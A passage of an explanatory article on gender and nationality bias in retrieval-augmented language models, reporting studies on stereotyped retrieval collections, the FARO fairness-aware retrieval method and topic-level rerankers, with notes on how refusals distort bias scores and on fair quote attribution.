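In the last two rows, average accuracy stayed at about 42%, but a 12-point lead for non-Europeans became an 8-point lead for Europeans. A reader who saw only the average might conclude that retrieval had no effect.

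Women lost about four points. When the woman was the right answer, the model more often gave an answer such as "Both" or "Neither" with retrieval, and it named the man less often, in 1.7% of cases compared with 4.3% without retrieval. Each row covers 4,800 questions but only 48 topics, so a few unusual topics could account for a change of four points. They are less likely to explain the 20-point swing between Europeans and non-Europeans.

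The order of the documents also affected the gap. For questions where both people were relevant, Wu and colleagues replaced two retrieved documents with one document for each candidate. Accuracy rose from 87.9% to about 96.5% whichever candidate's document came first. But when the man's document came first, the share of correct answers naming only the man was 13.3 points higher than the share naming only the woman, compared with a difference of 0.9 points when the woman's came first.

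### How a collection's bias reaches the answers

The make-up of the collection has a similar influence. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, used questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer. In one, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to say which of them was the secretary. The right answer is "unknown". Their bias score is

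100 × (stereotyped answers − opposite answers) ÷ all answers

They retrieved ten sentences for each question from collections with different shares of stereotypes, such as "women don't know how to drive". The remaining sentences reversed the stereotypes. These are the scores for gender in two models:

| Share of stereotyped sentences in the collection | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 10.0 | −2.4 |
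| 100% | 24.0 | 4.6 |
| 75% | 20.7 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 15.4 | −3.1 |
| 25% | 11.5 | −5.3 |
| 0% | 10.2 | −8.4 |

The scores fell steadily as the share of stereotypes fell, even though the prompt warned that the sentences might contain biases. But with a collection that had no stereotypes, Qwen2.5-7B was still about as biased as it was without retrieval. *No Free Lunch* (2024) likewise reports that retrieval can make answers less fair even when the collection is clean.

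Zhang and colleagues also gave the models text that did contain the answer. They conclude from averages over six models that the collection then mattered much less, but this isn't true of the two models in the table. Between the fully stereotyped and fully reversed collections, Qwen2.5-7B's score still changed by 10.6 points and Qwen2.5-14B's by 15.4. The rest of the prompt can therefore still influence a model that has been given the right answer.

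### Controlling the documents at each position

*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) presents a correction that uses this link between documents and answers. The paper's gender test has 220 questions about 55 occupations. One question asks for a philosopher whose work had impact and gives Plato and Susanne Langer as the options. Both are acceptable answers, but the model must choose one. The bias score R is the number of answers that choose the woman minus the number that choose the man, divided by the number of questions. It ranges from −1 (always the man) to 1 (always the woman).

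The first stage controls the mix of documents. A program searches biographies of women and men separately, then fills each position p in the prompt with a woman's biography with probability m(p). The average bias at that position is

E(p) = 2m(p) − 1

In the second stage, Zhao and colleagues try many combinations of these probabilities, record the model's answers and fit the formula

R = w(1)E(1) + w(2)E(2) + … + w(k)E(k) + b

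Each weight w(p) measures how strongly the document at position p affects the answers, and b is the bias that remains when the documents are balanced. Suppose a model reads two documents with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and b is −0.1. R is −0.1 when the documents are balanced. Putting a woman's biography first 60% of the time raises E(1) to 0.2, which brings R to 0.

The third stage selects the documents. It maximises their total relevance, measured by cosine similarity to the questions, while keeping the predicted R between −0.1 and 0.1. This limit applies to all the questions together, which makes the problem slow to solve directly when there are many questions. The algorithm, called FARO, instead gives each document an adjusted score:

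relevance − (μ ÷ number of questions) × w(p) × a

Here, a is 1 for a woman's biography and −1 for a man's, and μ sets how strongly the score favours one group. FARO tries 81 values of μ from −20 to 20. At each value, it picks the documents with the highest total adjusted score for each question. It then keeps the most relevant selection that meets the limit.

These are the results for gender with five documents. A relevance of 1 means that FARO kept the five most relevant of 20 candidates, and 0 means that it chose the five least relevant:

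| Model | R with ordinary retrieval | R with FARO | Relevance with FARO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.66 | −0.13 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.42 | −0.25 | 0.97 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.50 | −0.15 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.48 | −0.09 | 0.95 |

Llama chose the man in 54% of questions without retrieval, 83% with ordinary retrieval and 57% with FARO. About three quarters of the biographies were about men, so ordinary retrieval created most of the imbalance that FARO removed.

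The formula predicted that all four selections would meet the limit, but only Qwen's did. With two or three documents, all four models met the limit, though relevance fell to between 0.83 and 0.93. The formula predicted Gemma's answers poorly with five documents, which may explain why Gemma's bias fell least.

The test can't show whether the correction harms accuracy, because neither answer is wrong. Relevance is only a rough substitute, since a document can resemble the question without containing the fact needed to answer it.

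### Why refusing every question scores as unbiased

A refusal adds nothing to either side of R, so a system that refuses every question scores a perfect 0. Mistral did this on the gender questions without retrieval. Gemma refused 96.8% of them and got a nearly unbiased score of −0.03, even though the figures imply that it answered seven of the 220 questions and chose the man every time.

Zhao and colleagues warn that the score should be read alongside the refusal rate. They give refusal rates for ordinary retrieval (53.6% for Gemma with five documents) but not for FARO, so some of Gemma's improvement could come from refusing more often. The tests by Zhang and colleagues guard against this problem, because a model that always answers "unknown" gets every question wrong when the text contains the answer.

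Quote attribution needs the same safeguard, since a model that names no authors has no gap between groups.

### Opposite biases in different topics

FARO's limit on average bias could also miss a system that favours women on half of the questions and men on the other half, because its average could still be zero. Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found this pattern across nine topics from RoMQA, a set of questions with several right answers. The choices were one man and one woman who were both right, so the correct reply was "Both". Over all the questions, Llama 3 8B named only the man 9.3% of the time and only the woman 9.2%, but it favoured men by 2.1 percentage points on actors and filmmakers and women by 3.6 points on human rights.

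Park and colleagues therefore measure the gap in each topic, ignore its direction and average the results:

average gap = (|gap in topic 1| + … + |gap in topic 9|) ÷ 9

Their correction changes the reranker, a program that reads each search result together with the question and decides which results go into the prompt. In their system, the search returns 30 documents and the reranker keeps five. They train a separate version for each topic as follows:

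1. They measure which gender the system favours on the topic. The correction will favour the other one.
2. They give the language model each of the 30 documents on its own and sample five replies. If four of the five name only the woman, the document's vote share for her is 0.8.
3. They pair up documents from the same question. If the topic favours men, the preferred document in each pair is the one with the higher vote share for the woman. They use at most four pairs per question.
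4. They train the reranker to give the preferred documents higher scores without moving far from its original scores.

For each pair, the training minimises

−log σ(s₁ − s₂) + (λ ÷ 2) × [(s₁ − r₁)² + (s₂ − r₂)²]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the new scores of the preferred and the other document, r₁ and r₂ are their original scores, and σ(z) is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The first term is 0.69 when the two documents score equally and 0.13 when the preferred one scores 2 points higher. The second term penalises changes to the original scores, which reflect the documents' relevance, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

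Park and colleagues choose λ and the training speed that give the smallest gap on a separate set of questions, provided that accuracy there falls by no more than half a point. They then tested the rerankers on new RoMQA questions and on questions that they built from the same Wikipedia collection as Wu and colleagues:

| Method | RoMQA: average gap in points, accuracy | Wikipedia topics: average gap in points, accuracy |
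|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.69, 55.1% | 1.56, 89.9% |
| A reranker for each topic | 0.83, 55.2% | 0.94, 90.2% |
| Balanced numbers of documents about men and women | 1.93, 55.4% | 1.12, 92.1% |
| A reranker trained only for right answers | 1.70, 56.1% | 1.56, 89.9% |

The topic rerankers cut the average gap by 51% on RoMQA and 40% on the Wikipedia topics, with no loss of accuracy. A single reranker for all nine topics left the RoMQA gap at 1.75 points, because it pushed most topics in the same direction.

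Balancing the documents widened the gap on RoMQA. It may have worked better on the Wikipedia topics because it brought in more useful biographies, not because of the balance itself. In the uncorrected prompts for those topics, 32% of the documents weren't associated with either gender, and balancing could replace them with biographies.

Retrieving documents equally well for men and women didn't guarantee equal answers. On RoMQA, the woman's article reached the top five results more often than the man's in eight of the nine topics, but the model favoured the man in four of those eight.

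The gaps were small to begin with, and the choice of topics helped the method. Park and colleagues started with 16 topics that had enough questions and people, then dropped seven because the direction of the gap differed between separate samples. A correction trained on one of those seven could easily have widened the gap. Anyone applying the method to quotes would need enough quotes on each subject to tell which group the system favours.

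### One quote and one right author

Measuring gaps by topic would work for quotes too. A model might credit women more often for quotes about love and men more often for quotes about war, yet show no gap overall. Balancing the names in the prompt is riskier, because each quote has only one correct author.

The risk depends on the method. Suppose a program filled each of the five places by choosing one of four groups at random and taking a quote from it, much as in Zhao and colleagues' first stage. The true pair could appear only if the program picked its author's group at least once. The chance of missing that group all five times is (3/4)⁵, or 24%, so even a perfect search would lose the true pair for about that share of quotes.

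FARO's final selection would be much less likely to drop exact copies. With 220 questions and weights of at most 1, the adjustment can change the difference between two documents' scores by at most 2 × 20 ÷ 220 = 0.18. A true pair with a similarity of 1.0 would keep its place unless competing quotes scored above about 0.82. A slightly reworded quote with a similarity of 0.8 could lose its place to quotes that scored only 0.65.

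Raising the hit rate for the worse-served group doesn't involve this trade. The first and last rows of the next table repeat the earlier invented case, with a hit rate of 90% for group A and either 60% or 90% for group B. The middle row fills the places at random from four groups, and assumes that the true pair comes first in its group's results whenever the ordinary search would have found it:

| Change to the search | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | Gap in points |
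|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 62.8% | 27.4 |
| Fill each place from a random group | 73.5% | 50.3% | 23.3 |
| Raise B's hit rate to 90% | 90.2% | 89.2% | 1.0 |

Random balancing narrows the gap by four points, but only because A loses more accuracy than B. Raising B's hit rate does not lower A's accuracy. Developers could do this by adding quotes from poorly covered authors, recording common variants of each quote, and matching words as well as meanings. The added quotes could displace some of the five retrieved examples, but they couldn't outrank an exact copy.

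Another option is FairFT, proposed in *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025), which Park and colleagues describe as training the search to favour documents that make the fair answer more likely. For a quote, the fair answer is the right author, so the same training could improve both accuracy and fairness. But it wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap. In Park and colleagues' tests, the reranker trained only for right answers raised accuracy on RoMQA by a point and left the gap unchanged.

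Balancing the retrieved examples makes more sense when a user asks for several quotes about courage, since many authors would be acceptable. It could also spread misattributions more evenly when the correct quote-author pair is missing, but it would be better for the model to say that it doesn't know.

### Asking for the author

None of these changes to the search addresses the gap that Berman and colleagues found when every prompt already contained the true pair. Adding the author reminder closed that gap in all eleven models. The reminder also takes much less work than the two corrections from 2026. FARO needs a group label for every document and many trial runs for each model, and Park and colleagues' method needs the gender of every candidate and a trained reranker for each topic. The reminder needs no information about the authors, which matters because labels are hardest to find for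 little-known people.

Developers could put the reminder in the standing instructions so that users wouldn't have to ask. But when the search has missed the author's name, the reminder may encourage the model to guess. To address this, developers could tell the model to name the author only when the retrieved pairs include the quote, and otherwise to say that it couldn't confirm who wrote it. That would prevent some wrong credits, but authors whose quotes are missing from the collection would still go unnamed more often, so developers would also need to compare hit rates between groups.
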